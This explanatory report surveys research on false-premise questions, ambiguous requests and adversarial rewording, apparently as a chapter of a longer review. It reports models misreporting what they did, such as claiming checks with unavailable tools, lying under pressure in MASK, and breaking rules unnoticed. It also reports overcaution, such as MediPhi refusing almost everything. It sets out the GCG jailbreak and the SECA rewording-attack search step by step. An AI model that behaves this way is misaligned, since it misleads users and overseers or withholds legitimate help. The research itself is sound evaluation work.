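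Although the models in this study were prompted to identify incorrect or fabricated medical information, they accepted the false recommendation in 46.1% of discharge notes, compared with 8.9% for the Reddit myths, according to Dennstädt. One note advised patients with bleeding from an inflamed oesophagus to drink cold milk to soothe the symptoms, and several models accepted this advice.

Eyal Klang, one of the study's senior authors, concludes in the press release that the wording of a claim affects these models' responses more than its accuracy does. The gap between notes and Reddit posts only weakly supports this, because the two sets contained different claims. A myth that circulates on Reddit has probably attracted rebuttals, which could be in a model's training data. But a physician made up the advice about milk in one discharge note, so nobody had reason to rebut it beforehand.

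A better test of wording keeps the claim the same and changes the text around it. The researchers did this by adding justifications based on ten logical fallacies to false claims. Most of the fallacies lowered acceptance or made little difference. Saying that many people support the claim lowered acceptance by almost 20 percentage points on average. The two fallacies that raised acceptance were an appeal to authority, in which "a senior clinician with extensive experience" confirmed the claim, and a slippery slope argument, which warned that ignoring the claim could have serious medical consequences.

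Wording affects whether a model accepts a false claim, but adding more rhetoric doesn't reliably help an attacker. "Many people support this" may work as a warning sign because it often accompanies rumours, whereas a senior clinician's endorsement often accompanies sound advice. Any odd justification may also make a model more likely to report a problem, whether or not the claim is false. Low acceptance doesn't always reflect good judgement. MediPhi, a medical model, accepted none of the false claims, but only because it refused to answer almost everything.

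### Warning the model

The easiest remedy is to tell the model in the prompt to be careful. In Omar and colleagues' test, such an instruction cut the average hallucination rate from 66% to 44%, and GPT-4o's from 53% to 23%. *When Helpfulness Backfires*, the preprint of the drug-name study, reports a similar effect from telling models they could refuse. GPT-4o's refusals rose from 0 to 31 out of 50 and GPT-4's from 0 to 32, though the Llama models barely changed.

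Those gains were measured only on false requests, so they wouldn't show whether a line that makes a model doubt invented laboratory tests also makes it doubt real ones. To check for this kind of problem, Zhu and colleagues wrote 150 more cancer questions that physicians confirmed had no false presupposition. They used GEPA, an automatic method for improving prompts, to find the most effective warning they could. With that warning, the model corrected 80% of false presuppositions, roughly double the best score without it. But it also objected to a nonexistent presupposition in 41% of the sound questions, and its scores on other medical benchmarks fell by a tenth.

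A patient who is wrongly told that a good question rests on a mistake may trust the next correction less. For the council's assistant, a warning this aggressive would probably do more harm than good, because most residents who ask about parking aren't wrong about anything. A mild warning could still be worthwhile if someone also tests it on sound questions.

### Premises that take several steps to check

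In the examples so far, a model could in principle check the false part by itself. Shafiei and colleagues wrote 700 questions where it has to work out another fact first. One question is which Iranian wrestler won gold in the men's freestyle 125 kg class at the first Olympics where Zahra Nemati was the flag bearer. The model has to work out that those Games were Rio 2016 before it can check the wrestling results. No Iranian won that class in Rio, but the possible answers include Hassan Yazdani, who won freestyle gold there at 74 kg.

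The questions cover ten subjects in each of seven countries. Claude 3.5 Haiku extracted facts from Wikipedia pages and drafted questions from them. An expert reviewer then chose ten questions for each combination of country and subject, rewrote some, and checked that each premise was false in general, not just inconsistent with its source page. Each question offers three plausible wrong answers and "I do not know", which is the only answer counted as correct. Shafiei and colleagues tested six models, and all of them struggled across countries, subjects and types of reasoning.

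The extra step plausibly makes the falsehood harder to notice, because nothing in the wording links Iranian wrestling to a particular year. But the scoring doesn't separate models that find the error from models that lack the information. A model that works out that no Iranian won the class has to choose "I do not know" to get the point, even though the correct answer is "nobody". A model with no information about Nemati gets the same point by choosing the same option. And since every question contains a falsehood, a model that always chose "I do not know" would score 100%. MultiHoax therefore gives better evidence that models choose plausible names when they shouldn't than that they can follow the steps and find the error.

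### Nonsense that sounds expert

The question about a permit's shear tolerance is meaningless because permits have no shear tolerance. Peter Gostev's BullshitBench v2 tests how models respond to questions like this. Its 100 nonsense questions use real terminology from software, finance, law, medicine and physics, and were built with 13 techniques. Arena, a company that ranks AI models, publishes the results. Three model judges grade each reply green if it clearly rejects the question, amber if it raises some problems but still engages with the premise, and red if it answers as though the question made sense. The judges agree about 80% of the time.

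Across 88 configurations of models and reasoning settings, the share of green replies ranged from 2% to 91%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored highest, and Claude models took the top 11 places. The best model from another developer, Alibaba's Qwen 3.5, reached 78%. The multi-agent version of Grok 4.20 reached 67%, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro each reached 48%, and DeepSeek V3.2 reached 13%. These results cover models available in early 2026, before Claude Opus 5.

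Arena found that generating a long stretch of reasoning before replying did not reliably help models notice nonsense, and in several model families it lowered the score. Arena suggests that training for reasoning rewards models for solving whatever problem they receive, so they use the extra tokens to construct an answer. That fits the incentive to guess that Kalai and colleagues describe, but nobody has tested it here. Arena also claims that reasoning made results worse for most families outside Anthropic. This is harder to assess because its comparison of thinking and non-thinking variants includes only the models that got worse.

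Larger models tend to do better, but size doesn't fully explain the ranking either, since DeepSeek V3.2 has 685 billion parameters and Qwen 3.5 has 397 billion. Arena infers that developers can train models to detect nonsense. This is plausible, and Anthropic at least measures a related failure. The honesty evaluations in its system card for Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) include a false-premise test, and its card for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) has one too. But these tests don't show that Anthropic trained its models against the failure, and the ranking doesn't show which training choices made the difference.

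The scoring may also exaggerate Claude's lead. Ashita Orbis' *BullshitBench v2*, a critique on a personal website, argues that the benchmark rewards a style of reply as well as detection. Suppose a model replies to the permit question that "shear tolerance" isn't a property of permits, then guesses that the resident wants to know about sharing a permit between two bays and explains the rules. That reply notices the problem and may be more helpful than a flat rejection, but it could be rated amber, and only green counts towards the headline ranking. The objection has some force for models in the middle of the table, but less for those at the bottom if most of their replies were red.

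### One model, five tests

Scores on false premises vary so much that it is hard to tell whether the models or the tests cause the variation. Five of the tests include GPT-4o, so its results help separate the effect of the test from that of the model. The table converts those results to the share of replies that avoided the falsehood, by each test's own standard and without any added warning.

| Test | What the prompt asked for | Falsehood avoided |
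|---|---|---|
| The *Lancet Digital Health* study, as reported by Dennstädt | Identify false medical information | 89.4% |
| Omar and colleagues | Respond to a case with one invented detail | 47% |
| BullshitBench v2, from Arena | Answer a meaningless question | 12% |
| *Cancer-Myth*, from Zhu and colleagues | Answer a patient's question | 5.8% |
| *When helpfulness backfires* | Carry out a request about two names for one drug | 0% |

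The tests use different falsehoods and different standards, and *Cancer-Myth* was especially hard for GPT-4o, so the exact order of the results means little. But GPT-4o did far better when asked to look for a falsehood than when given another task in a prompt that contained one. Users with a mistaken belief nearly always write the second kind of prompt, since people don't ask for a check on what they already think is true.

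Whether a model corrects a false premise depends on the premise as well as the task. Shafiei and colleagues note that recent models easily handle the absurd questions used in early test sets, such as "How many eyes does the sun have?" GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 rejected all eleven vaccine myths, yet neither corrected more than 43% of the presuppositions in *Cancer-Myth*. The models' age can't explain that gap, since the same two models were tested on both. The vaccine myths are widely documented and were the subject of the conversation, whereas in *Cancer-Myth* a less familiar mistake appears within a patient's story and the question is about something else.

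Newer models often do better than older ones on the same questions, but not always. The Stack's *Claude is much better at calling bull on nonsense prompts* reports that until the third quarter of 2025, models of every brand accepted the benchmark's nonsense at least half the time. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 43% on BullshitBench v2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 79% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 91%. OpenAI's best score rose from 12% with GPT-4o to 48% with GPT-5.4. Arena describes this as not much improvement, although it is a fourfold increase. Google's score fell from 48% with Gemini 3 Pro to 37% with Gemini 3.1 Pro. According to Respan, a software vendor, a 2026 follow-up to Omar and colleagues' test found that GPT-5 elaborated on the invented detail 65% of the time, compared with 53% for GPT-4o. That figure is second-hand, but if it is right, a hospital that replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 would have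 made this problem worse.

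## What happens when the question is ambiguous or incomplete?

An ambiguous question can lead an AI model to an unsupported claim even when the question contains no false premise. If someone asks a council's AI assistant "How much is a parking permit?", the assistant may assume they mean a resident's permit and answer "A permit costs £60 a year" without stating that assumption. The council's documents support that price only for residents' permits, and visitors pay a different price.

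Ambiguous or incomplete questions are common even in tests that researchers treat as having one right answer. *Who is the richest club in the championship?* (2026) used a language model to find underspecified questions in several benchmarks, including about 16% of the questions in TriviaQA and more than half of those in FRAMES. When the researchers added the missing details without changing the expected answers, models' accuracy consistently improved. Some answers marked wrong on these benchmarks may therefore be correct under another reading of the question.

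### What a question can leave out

Some questions don't make clear which person or thing the user means. *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) gives the example "Who played Annie?", which has different answers for the 1982, 1999 and 2014 versions. Other questions lack a time or a place. "Who was the president?" needs a year, and "When does MasterChef Junior start in 2018?" has one answer in the United States and another in Britain.

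A missing quantity can be more dangerous. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a dog owner who has a prescription for 5 mg of prednisone per kilogram and asks how much to give, without mentioning the dog's weight. The answer is 50 mg for a 10 kg dog and 150 mg for a 30 kg dog. The paper calls this "underspecified context", because the owner's intent is clear but a necessary fact is missing. It uses "underspecified intent" for questions like the one about permits, where it is unclear what the user wants. A web search can't supply the dog's weight, since only the owner can weigh the dog.

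Users also refer to things the model doesn't have. They ask for a summary of a letter they forgot to attach, or ask the model to check a bank balance with a tool it doesn't have. The model can detect this without outside knowledge by comparing the request with what is in the prompt. But it can still produce a plausible summary of the missing letter.

### Quoting the answer under the other reading

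Someone can exploit an ambiguous question without getting the model to say anything they know is false. Suppose an anti-council campaigner asks the assistant for the price of a parking permit and gets the reply "A permit costs £60." He posts a screenshot under the headline "Council charges £60 for your mother to visit". The screenshot is genuine, and £60 is the right price for a resident's permit. But the headline presents it as the price of a visitor's permit, which the assistant's answer doesn't rule out.

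This would be hard to detect from the question, because honest residents ask the same thing every day. The best protection is to state the condition in the same sentence as the price. If the assistant had answered "A resident's permit costs £60 a year", the campaigner would have had to crop or edit the reply. The campaigner is invented, and the experiments below test accidental ambiguity, so they can show how often models give answers that could be exploited this way, but not how often anyone exploits them.

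### Recognising ambiguity and answering anyway

Su and Cardie tested ten models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 1,000 questions from the AmbigQA dataset. Human annotators had marked 575 of the questions as ambiguous, with an average of about four readings each. The models had to say whether each question was ambiguous in one setting and just answer it in the other.

When asked to judge whether questions were ambiguous, most models recognised a majority of the ambiguous ones, often 60–80%. When asked to answer the same questions, they almost always answered them. The Claude models asked for clarification most often, but on only about 5% of ambiguous questions. Adding retrieved Wikipedia passages to the prompt made requests for clarification even rarer. Su and Cardie suggest that the passages signal that the question is answerable. If so, retrieval could make the council's assistant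 less likely to ask which permit the resident means, because a passage about residents' permits makes the question seem answerable.

The models may have recognised less than the title *Knowing but Not Showing* implies. Most of them also labelled many clear questions as ambiguous, and a model that called every question ambiguous would score 100% on the ambiguous ones. GPT-4 had the opposite bias, correctly labelling roughly 90% of the clear questions but only 15–27% of the ambiguous ones. There is much stronger evidence that models rarely asked than that they recognised when to ask.

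### Agents with incomplete instructions

Newer models seem to ask for clarification more often when they work as agents, carrying out tasks with software tools. In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote full instructions for 48 tasks, such as setting directory permissions or transcribing audio, then made versions in which the goal, the context or the rules were ambiguous or missing. They tested five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4 Pro, in four harnesses (the software that gives a model its tools and assembles its prompts). They ran every combination three times, for a total of 20,160 runs.

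Agents with incomplete instructions asked for clarification in 8.5–10.7% of runs in three of the harnesses and in 26.6% of runs in the fourth, NullClaw. All four harnesses used the same five models, so developers may be able to change how often a model asks without retraining it. But because only one harness had a much higher rate, it is hard to tell which of its features caused the increase.

Nobody replied to the agents' questions, so Huang and colleagues estimated what replies would have been worth. Let *C* be 1 if the agent asked a question in a run and 0 if it didn't, let *J* be 1 if the run succeeded and 0 if it failed, and let *F* be the average success of the same model and harness on the same task with full instructions. The estimated result of the run is

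(1 − *C*) × *J* + *C* × *F*

If the model doesn't ask a clarifying question, the run keeps its actual result, and if it does ask one, the run gets the result expected from full instructions. This is optimistic because it assumes the user's reply would supply everything missing.

| Missing from the instructions | Finished the task | Finished it within the rules | Estimate if users had replied |
|---|---|---|---|
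| Nothing | 77.0% | 76.5% | n/a |
| The goal | 13.8% | 12.5% | 36.6% |
| The context | 21.0% | 19.4% | 29.1% |
| The rules | 77.5% | 0.0% | 3.2% |

In the second row, an agent that stopped to ask about the goal counted as not finishing, so some of the unfinished tasks reflect good judgment. Replies to the agents' questions would have nearly tripled the success rate in that row. When the rules were missing, agents finished as often as they did with full instructions, but every run that finished broke a rule. Huang and colleagues judged these runs by rules that the agents hadn't received, so 0% is a harsh score. Still, the result suggests that agents rarely check what they are allowed to do when nobody has told them, and a user who sees a finished task has little reason to suspect a problem.

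### Reasoning models fill the gap

Kirichenko and colleagues tested 20 models on 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, including underspecified ones. They counted a reply as an abstention if it expressed uncertainty, added a caveat or pointed out what was missing. Even by this generous standard, results ranged from almost perfect on one set of questions with no known answer to almost zero on MediQ, a set of medical questions. Larger models were hardly better; Llama models with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters abstained about equally well.

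Kirichenko and colleagues made some of the questions by taking ordinary mathematics problems and deleting everything before the final question. For example, "Priya buys three permits at £20 each. How much does she spend?" (an invented example) would become "How much does she spend?" To isolate the effect of training models to reason step by step, they compared two reasoning models with the models that developers had trained them from. The reasoning models abstained 24% less on average, and they were worse even in mathematics and science, the subjects they had trained on. They often invented the missing information and then solved the problem.

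Letting one of these models, s1.1, reason for longer made it more accurate on answerable questions, but it abstained about as often as before on one set of unanswerable mathematics problems and less often on another. The reasoning text contained more expressions of uncertainty than the final answers did. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models have an internal signal of whether a problem is solvable but don't abstain when it indicates that the problem is unsolvable.

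Training is a likely explanation. Kirichenko and colleagues followed an open model, Tülu 3, through its post-training stages. Abstention improved on most kinds of question during the early stages but fell sharply on questions with missing context, perhaps because the training examples included few of them. Abstention then got worse in the last stage, which rewarded verifiably correct answers to mathematics problems and similar tasks. If every training problem has an answer, training never rewards a model for recognizing an unanswerable question. This resembles the incentive to guess that Kalai and colleagues describe.

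The 24% figure comes from two open models that are well over a year old. OpenAI's o1 gave mixed results when the researchers varied its reasoning effort. The model that scored the replies was right only 88% of the time on a human-labelled sample, so small differences between models mean little. The comparison is good evidence that training for reasoning can make models worse at abstaining, but developers might well avoid this by including unanswerable problems in that training.

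### Missing files, images and tools

Anthropic uses the term "input hallucination" for cases where a model answers as though it had received something that isn't there. Its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview has a section on the problem. *Anthropic says Claude Opus 4.7 has a 92% honesty rate, less sycophancy* (2026), a news article about a model released the same month, reports scores on two tests, one with prompts that request an unavailable tool and the other with prompts that refer to missing context.

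| Model | Honest about the unavailable tool | Honest about the missing context |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 89.5% | 91.8% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 84.8% | 93.8% |

The article's publisher says it couldn't independently verify Anthropic's results. If the results are right, Mythos Preview, the more capable model, failed on about 15% of the tool prompts, compared with about 10% for Opus 4.7. Failures at that rate matter more for an agent than for a chatbot. For example, if an agent reports checking a payment with a tool it doesn't have, the user may not learn that the check never happened until the payment bounces.

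OpenAI included a test called "CharXiv missing image" in its launch presentation for GPT-5 in August 2025. CharXiv is a set of questions about charts in scientific papers, which a model can't answer from the chart if the image is missing. The slide is an unreliable source for the results. According to PC Gamer, it showed "coding deception" rates of 50% for GPT-5 and 47.4% for the older model o3, but the bar for o3 was about three times as tall. It is also debatable whether OpenAI should have presented the missing-image test alongside deception, since a model that answers a question about an absent chart could be guessing rather than trying to mislead the user.

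### Good citations for the wrong question

Checking an answer's citations may not reveal that the model has misread the question. Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, studied deep research agents, which run many searches and write long reports with references. They looked at how three junior researchers reworded their questions after seeing an agent's answer. In 176 cases, the final question contained information missing from the first. The junior researchers had most often left out the scope, such as a period or a population (45%), followed by a precise technical term (37%) and a preference about the answer (33%).

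Wen and colleagues then removed the same kinds of information from benchmark questions. In one, they replaced "NSAIDs", a class of anti-inflammatory drugs, with "pain relievers". Three agents answered both versions, and a model judge graded every answer against the full question. The answers to the vaguer questions met the user's needs less well, especially when the scope or a technical term was missing, and more of their content answered something the user hadn't asked. The share of cited documents that supported the claims they were cited for didn't change significantly for the two agents whose citations the researchers could check.

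When a question was vaguer, the agents' search queries usually contained a larger share of words that did not appear in the user's question, the earlier searches or the retrieved documents. Wen and colleagues suggest that these words, which supplied some of the missing detail, came from the agents' training. The agents rarely told the user that they had added detail. Their most common response to a vague question was to answer with no sign of having noticed that anything was missing.

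### When is it worth asking?

Asking a clarifying question takes the user's time, so it isn't always the right choice. Suppose a question has two readings, a wrong answer causes the user 5 units of trouble, and a clarifying question causes 1. If the model answers the likelier reading, which has probability *p*, without asking, the expected trouble is 5 × (1 − *p*). That is 5 × 0.4 = 2 units when the readings are split 60/40, so asking is better, but 0.5 units at 90/10, so asking is worse. The break-even point is 80/20.

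The assistant can also answer and state its assumption: "Assuming you mean a resident's permit, it costs £60 a year." If the assumption is wrong and the user notices, correcting it takes one more turn, a loss of 1 unit. If the user doesn't notice, the loss is still 5 units. The average loss depends on how often users notice.

| Odds of the two readings | Answer silently | Ask | State the assumption; users notice half the errors | State the assumption; users notice 90% of errors |
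|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60/40 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 0.56 |
| 80/20 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.28 |
| 90/10 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.14 |

In this model, stating the assumption is always better than answering silently. It is also better than asking, unless the readings are about equally likely and users are inattentive. The penalties are invented, and a real assistant would have to estimate the odds, which Su and Cardie's results suggest it may do badly. If a wrong answer carries a penalty of 100, as a wrong dose might, asking is better than answering silently whenever the chance of a misreading is above 1%. Stating an assumption is little use if an agent deletes a file before the user reads it.

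For some questions, a chatbot doesn't have to make the choice. For example, it can tell the dog's owner to multiply the dog's weight in kilograms by 5 mg, which is correct for any dog on that prescription.

In three of the four conditions Wen and colleagues tested, answers lost more quality when the agent stated an assumption than when it showed no sign of noticing the missing information. This may not be evidence against stating assumptions. Wen and colleagues suggest that agents notice mainly the most serious gaps, so the answers with stated assumptions may have come from harder questions. The test also had no user who could read the assumption and correct it, so it didn't measure the main benefit of stating one.

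### The cost of asking too much

An assistant that questions every request would be of little use, and developers try to prevent this. In its system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI includes "Requesting Unnecessary Confirmations" in its tests of deceptive behaviour, because GPT-5.1 Thinking had done this. According to *Claude Opus 4.7*, a page of notes on a personal website, Anthropic's standing instructions for that model favour making "a reasonable attempt now" over asking the user questions first. That is sensible when drafting a birthday message, but it could also discourage the model from asking about the dog's weight.

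*Asking What Matters* (2026), which studied underspecified programming tasks, found that an agent that asks too many questions can waste the user's effort without improving the result. The user's replies also add irrelevant or unusable information to the prompt, which offsets whatever the agent gains from them.

Developers can make a model more selective about when to answer and when to ask. Kirichenko and colleagues wrote a system prompt (instructions placed before the conversation) describing situations in which a model shouldn't give a definite answer. The prompt increased abstention without significantly increasing the share of abstentions that were inappropriate. Training can go further. *CLEAT* (2026) trained an agent to ask when the answer was likely to be worth the interruption, and the agent asked for clarification on 85.6% of vague instructions. It made the right decision about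 whether to ask on 83.95% of all instructions, vague and clear. If both figures come from the same test set, the lower overall score means it asked needlessly on more than 16% of the clear instructions. At that rate, a council assistant that receives mostly clear questions from residents would still ask for a lot of unnecessary clarification.

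## Can rewording or repetition alone overturn a correct answer?

Some models change a correct answer when a user merely rewords the question, and some do so when a user repeats a false statement or keeps insisting. For example, "How much is a resident's permit?" and "What does the council charge a resident for a permit?" are both clear questions with no false premise. If the council's assistant answers £60 to one, it should answer £60 to the other, because the new wording adds no evidence about the price.

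### From gibberish to natural rewording

The idea of searching for inputs that break a model comes largely from image recognition. Researchers altered pictures in ways people couldn't see, and the software misclassified them. In 2023, a method called Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) applied a similar idea to chatbots. It adds a string of tokens to a prompt, then uses the model's gradients (measures of how a small change in the input would change the output) to find token swaps that make a chosen reply more likely. Its inventors wanted to use it to jailbreak models. The strings it produces usually look like gibberish.

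Gibberish prompts reveal little about how a model treats people who write normally, so *SECA* (Liang, Peng and colleagues, 2025) looked for natural rewordings that keep a question's meaning. It ruled out prompts that ask for a false answer, because a model that gives one is only following instructions. It also ruled out edits that change the numbers in an equation, because a different reply isn't a mistake when the correct answer has changed too.

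They treat the search as an optimisation problem:

maximise log *P*(*y*\* | *x*), subject to *SE*(*x*, *x*₀) = 1 and *x* ∈ *X*

Here *x*₀ is the original question, *x* is the rewording and *y*\* is a wrong answer chosen in advance. *P*(*y*\* | *x*) is the probability that the target model gives that wrong answer to the reworded question. *SE* equals 1 if the two questions mean the same thing, and *X* is the set of fluent prompts. The search works as follows:

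1. Start with a multiple-choice question that the target model gets right, and set *y*\* to its most probable wrong option.
2. Have a cheap language model propose three rewordings of each current candidate. The search keeps up to three candidates at a time.
3. Measure how probable each rewording makes *y*\*, and discard those that don't beat the best so far.
4. Have a stronger model check the rest. Each question must imply the other, the rewording must not add or omit information, and the meaning and the correct answer must stay the same.
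5. Keep the three most effective candidates and repeat, for up to 30 rounds.

The search doesn't check fluency separately, because Liang and colleagues assume a language model's rewordings will be fluent. They tested this afterwards by using an older model, GPT-2, to measure how predictable the text was. An attack takes about two minutes. It needs the target model's probabilities but not its gradients, so it also works on some commercial models.

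### How often a rewording succeeds

Liang and colleagues used 347 questions in 16 subjects from MMLU, a multiple-choice test. Before the rewording, all the target models had given the correct option to each question the highest probability. A rewording counted as a successful attack if the model chose a wrong option and then gave an explanation that a judge model classed as a hallucination. In one case, the correct answer to a simple equation was 12. After a rewording, the model chose 8 and explained that doubling 8 gives 24.

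The models generated answers with some randomness, so the researchers also counted how often at least one of 30 tries was wrong. These figures are simple averages across the 16 subjects.

| Model | Original question, one try | Original question, 30 tries | Reworded question, one try | Reworded question, 30 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 7% | 56% | 29% | 83% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | under 1% | 7% | 17% | 33% |
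| GPT-4o-Mini | under 1% | 1% | 18% | 28% |
| GPT-4.1-Nano | under 1% | 5% | 25% | 35% |

The one-try columns are more informative, because 30 tries give a model many chances to get even the original question wrong. Llama-3-8B got more than half of the original questions wrong at least once in 30 tries. GPT-4o-Mini almost never did, but it got about one in six reworded questions wrong on the first try.

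GCG did much worse. On the three open models where Liang and colleagues could run it, it succeeded on 0.6% to 10% of questions within 30 tries, a lower rate than with the original questions and no attack. Adding gibberish seems to have made the chosen wrong answer less likely from the start, and the search couldn't make up the difference. They ran GCG with a small search to fit the available memory, so this comparison may understate how effective it can be.

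The weakest part of the experiment is the claim that the rewordings keep the original meaning. Liang and colleagues report almost no changes in meaning, but they measured this with the same model that had filtered the rewordings during the search. Two people checked a sample of the pairs that the model had accepted, and one rejected 23% and the other 32%. In the published rewordings of a question about the wild ancestor of maize, "wild" becomes "ancient" and later "historical", although an ancient plant could have been a crop. Some of the successes may therefore be reasonable answers to a slightly different question.

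### Rewording a question about a document

An assistant that answers from documents should be harder to mislead this way, because the answer is in the prompt. Sharma, Formento and Lomuscio tested this in *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks* (August 2026). They gave the model the same passages with every wording, so a failed document search couldn't explain a wrong answer. The models wrote free-form answers instead of choosing an option. For commercial models, the researchers replaced the probability of a wrong answer with a score from a model judge, so their version of SECA needs only the text of the replies.

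They tested ten models on three sets of questions. The table shows the share of answers from two of OpenAI's models that were faithful to the supplied passages.

| Questions | GPT-5-mini: original | GPT-5-mini: reworded | GPT-5-chat: original | GPT-5-chat: reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANAH-v2 (general topics) | 100% | 76% | 100% | 90% |
| FailSafeQA (financial documents) | 94% | 72% | 96% | 82% |
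| FaithEval (deliberately false passages) | 72% | 22% | 92% | 38% |

The large drops on FaithEval are easy to misread because its passages contradict common knowledge, which makes an answer that follows them false. A model that ignores such a passage has failed to follow its evidence, but its answer may be true, so it hasn't necessarily misinformed anyone. The other two sets are a better guide to how the council's assistant might behave. Results there also varied by model, and MiniMax-M2.1's score fell from 98% to 46% on the financial documents.

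Many of the failures didn't contradict the text either. Sharma and colleagues classed 29% of the successful SECA attacks on commercial models as faulty reasoning, 23% as abstentions or hedges, 11% as misreadings and 11% as unsupported or fabricated content. For the open models, they searched for rewordings that would produce the reply "Unable to answer", and 56% of the successes were abstentions. Refusing to give a permit price that is in the documents is unhelpful, but it isn't an unsupported claim. The headline success rates therefore overstate how often rewording made a model assert something without evidence.

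Another of their attacks left the question unchanged and added at most three tokens that added no meaning. Llama-3.2-3B then gave unfaithful answers to 82% of the FaithEval questions it had previously answered faithfully. This suggests that a small model's use of a document can be so unstable that almost any change, not just elaborate rewording, disrupts it.

### Pressing a model about a scene that doesn't exist

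A user can also press a model without improving the question. In *What About the Scene with the Hitler Reference?*, a study led by researchers at the Rochester Institute of Technology, Dutta, Datta and colleagues (2025) asked models about 1,000 popular films. After small talk about favourite characters and scenes, the user asked about the scene with the Hitler reference, then insisted that they meant an explicit reference. The researchers estimate that only 11.6% of the films contain one.

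The opening question has a false premise for most of the films, but the second message adds only persistence. Across 12 models, the models confirmed such a scene for an average of 41% of films after the first message and 53% after the second.

Dutta and colleagues then ran a more systematic test called HAUNT. Each model wrote two true and two false statements about every film. In a separate conversation, it labelled each statement true, false or "I don't know". Finally, a user presented the two false statements as favourite scenes. The last column of the table shows how often the model accepted them.

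| Model | Confirmed a Hitler reference after one message | After two messages | Accepted its own false scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 7.8% | 9.2% | very few |
| Grok 4 | 34.1% | 39.3% | 11.2% |
| GPT-5 | 46.1% | 67.9% | 13.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50.0% | 55.7% | 58.7% |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 58.5% | 77.3% | 64.6% |

GPT-5 did far better in the last column than in the Hitler test, perhaps because a passing reference is hard to rule out in any film, whereas a false scene often contradicts the plot. Claude's low scores in the Hitler test are only partly good, because it confirmed fewer references than the films contain and so must have missed or denied some real ones.

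HAUNT doesn't need researchers to establish the facts of every film, which makes it easy to repeat on new models. But as Dutta and colleagues acknowledge, a model might have written a "false" statement that was true, then corrected itself when the user mentioned it. This probably explains little of the result for Gemini, which labelled 94% of its own statements consistently and still accepted most of its false scenes. Gemini and DeepSeek also often praised the user's choice, which fits the trained tendency to agree.

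### Repeating a false statement 50 times

Repeating a claim provides no new reason to believe it. In a study published in *Scientific Reports* in 2026, Rodriguez, Hansen and colleagues at the University of Arizona wrote 100 false statements, such as "a square has five sides", and repeated each one to models up to 50 times in the same chat. According to Financial Express, GPT-3.5 rejected 96 of the statements at first but had accepted 18 of those 96 after 50 repetitions. In 34 of the 100 conversations, it rejected a statement, accepted it and then rejected it again.

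Under repetition, the seven models tested affirmed between 0.08% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) and 12.3% (GPT-3.5) of false statements. If every statement ran for the full 50 rounds, 0.08% would be four replies out of 5,000. Kelley reports for the university in *Study* that all seven affirmed false statements more readily on obscure subjects. DeepSeek-R1 appeared the easiest to persuade by argument, but mainly because it replied with sarcasm that the researchers couldn't interpret reliably.

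Developers have replaced all seven of these models, including GPT-3.5, which powered ChatGPT at its launch in 2022. The gap between GPT-3.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet suggests considerable progress, although Marvin Slepian, the study's senior author, says the same problems remain unfixed after three years of research.

It is also unclear how much of the change in GPT-3.5's answers comes from repetition. Even without pressure, Llama-3-8B's answers varied enough that it got many MMLU questions wrong at least once in 30 tries. To isolate the effect of repetition, researchers would need to compare repeating a statement 50 times in one chat with making it once in each of 50 separate chats.

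Repetition seems more effective when it comes with arguments. *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (Tan et al., 2025) reports that under sustained misleading persuasion, GPT-4o answered only 27% of questions correctly on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. The test also includes users who correct the model's real mistakes, which is useful because a model that never changed its answer would resist every false claim but also ignore every valid correction.

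### Contradicting a stated belief

A model that repeats a falsehood under pressure may have lacked the right answer, or it may have had the answer and contradicted it. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) presents a test that tries to separate these cases. The test defines a model's belief as the answer the model gives consistently when nothing in the prompt pushes it towards a falsehood. The model is inaccurate if its belief differs from the truth. It lies, by the test's definition, if its statement under pressure differs from its belief in a situation where the statement would mislead someone.

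To find the model's belief, *B*, the researchers ask about the fact three times in neutral terms, and add two indirect questions when the answer is yes or no. If the answers conflict, they record no belief. They then give the model a prompt that gives it a reason to say something false. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) lists six kinds of such prompts, including requests for invented statistics, drafts that already contain a falsehood, and conversations where the model has to defend its own earlier falsehood. Ren and colleagues avoided prompts that claim "new evidence suggests" something, because a model could reasonably change its answer when given one.

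Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied in 26.6% of about 1,500 examples, GPT-4o in 44.5% and Grok 2 in 63%. These results are from March 2025, and developers have since replaced the models. No model was clearly honest in more than 46% of cases, because models often evaded the question, which doesn't count as lying in MASK. Among 27 models, those trained with more computing power held more accurate beliefs (a rank correlation of 0.87, where 1 would be a perfect match) but tended to be less honest (−0.60). This is good evidence that a model that answers neutral questions accurately won't necessarily keep to those answers under pressure.

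"Lying" is a strong word for some of these cases, because a user who asks a model for disinformation isn't deceived when the model writes it. The text can still deceive other readers, for example if a news organisation publishes an article based on it. Liang and colleagues excluded requests for disinformation from SECA because a model that complies is only following instructions. A high MASK score doesn't show how easily a user could talk the model out of a correct answer.

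### Was the answer missing or fragile?

When a rewording flips a correct answer, the model may never have reliably known it. On a question with four options, a model that guesses will be right a quarter of the time. SECA started from questions that the models got right in one wording, so some lucky guesses would get through. A stricter standard like MASK's would help exclude them. Researchers could put each question to a model in ten ordinary wordings before searching for one that makes it fail. If the model gets only six right, its original correct answer is weak evidence that it knew the answer. If it gets all ten right and fails only on an optimised wording, the rewording has overturned an answer it knew.

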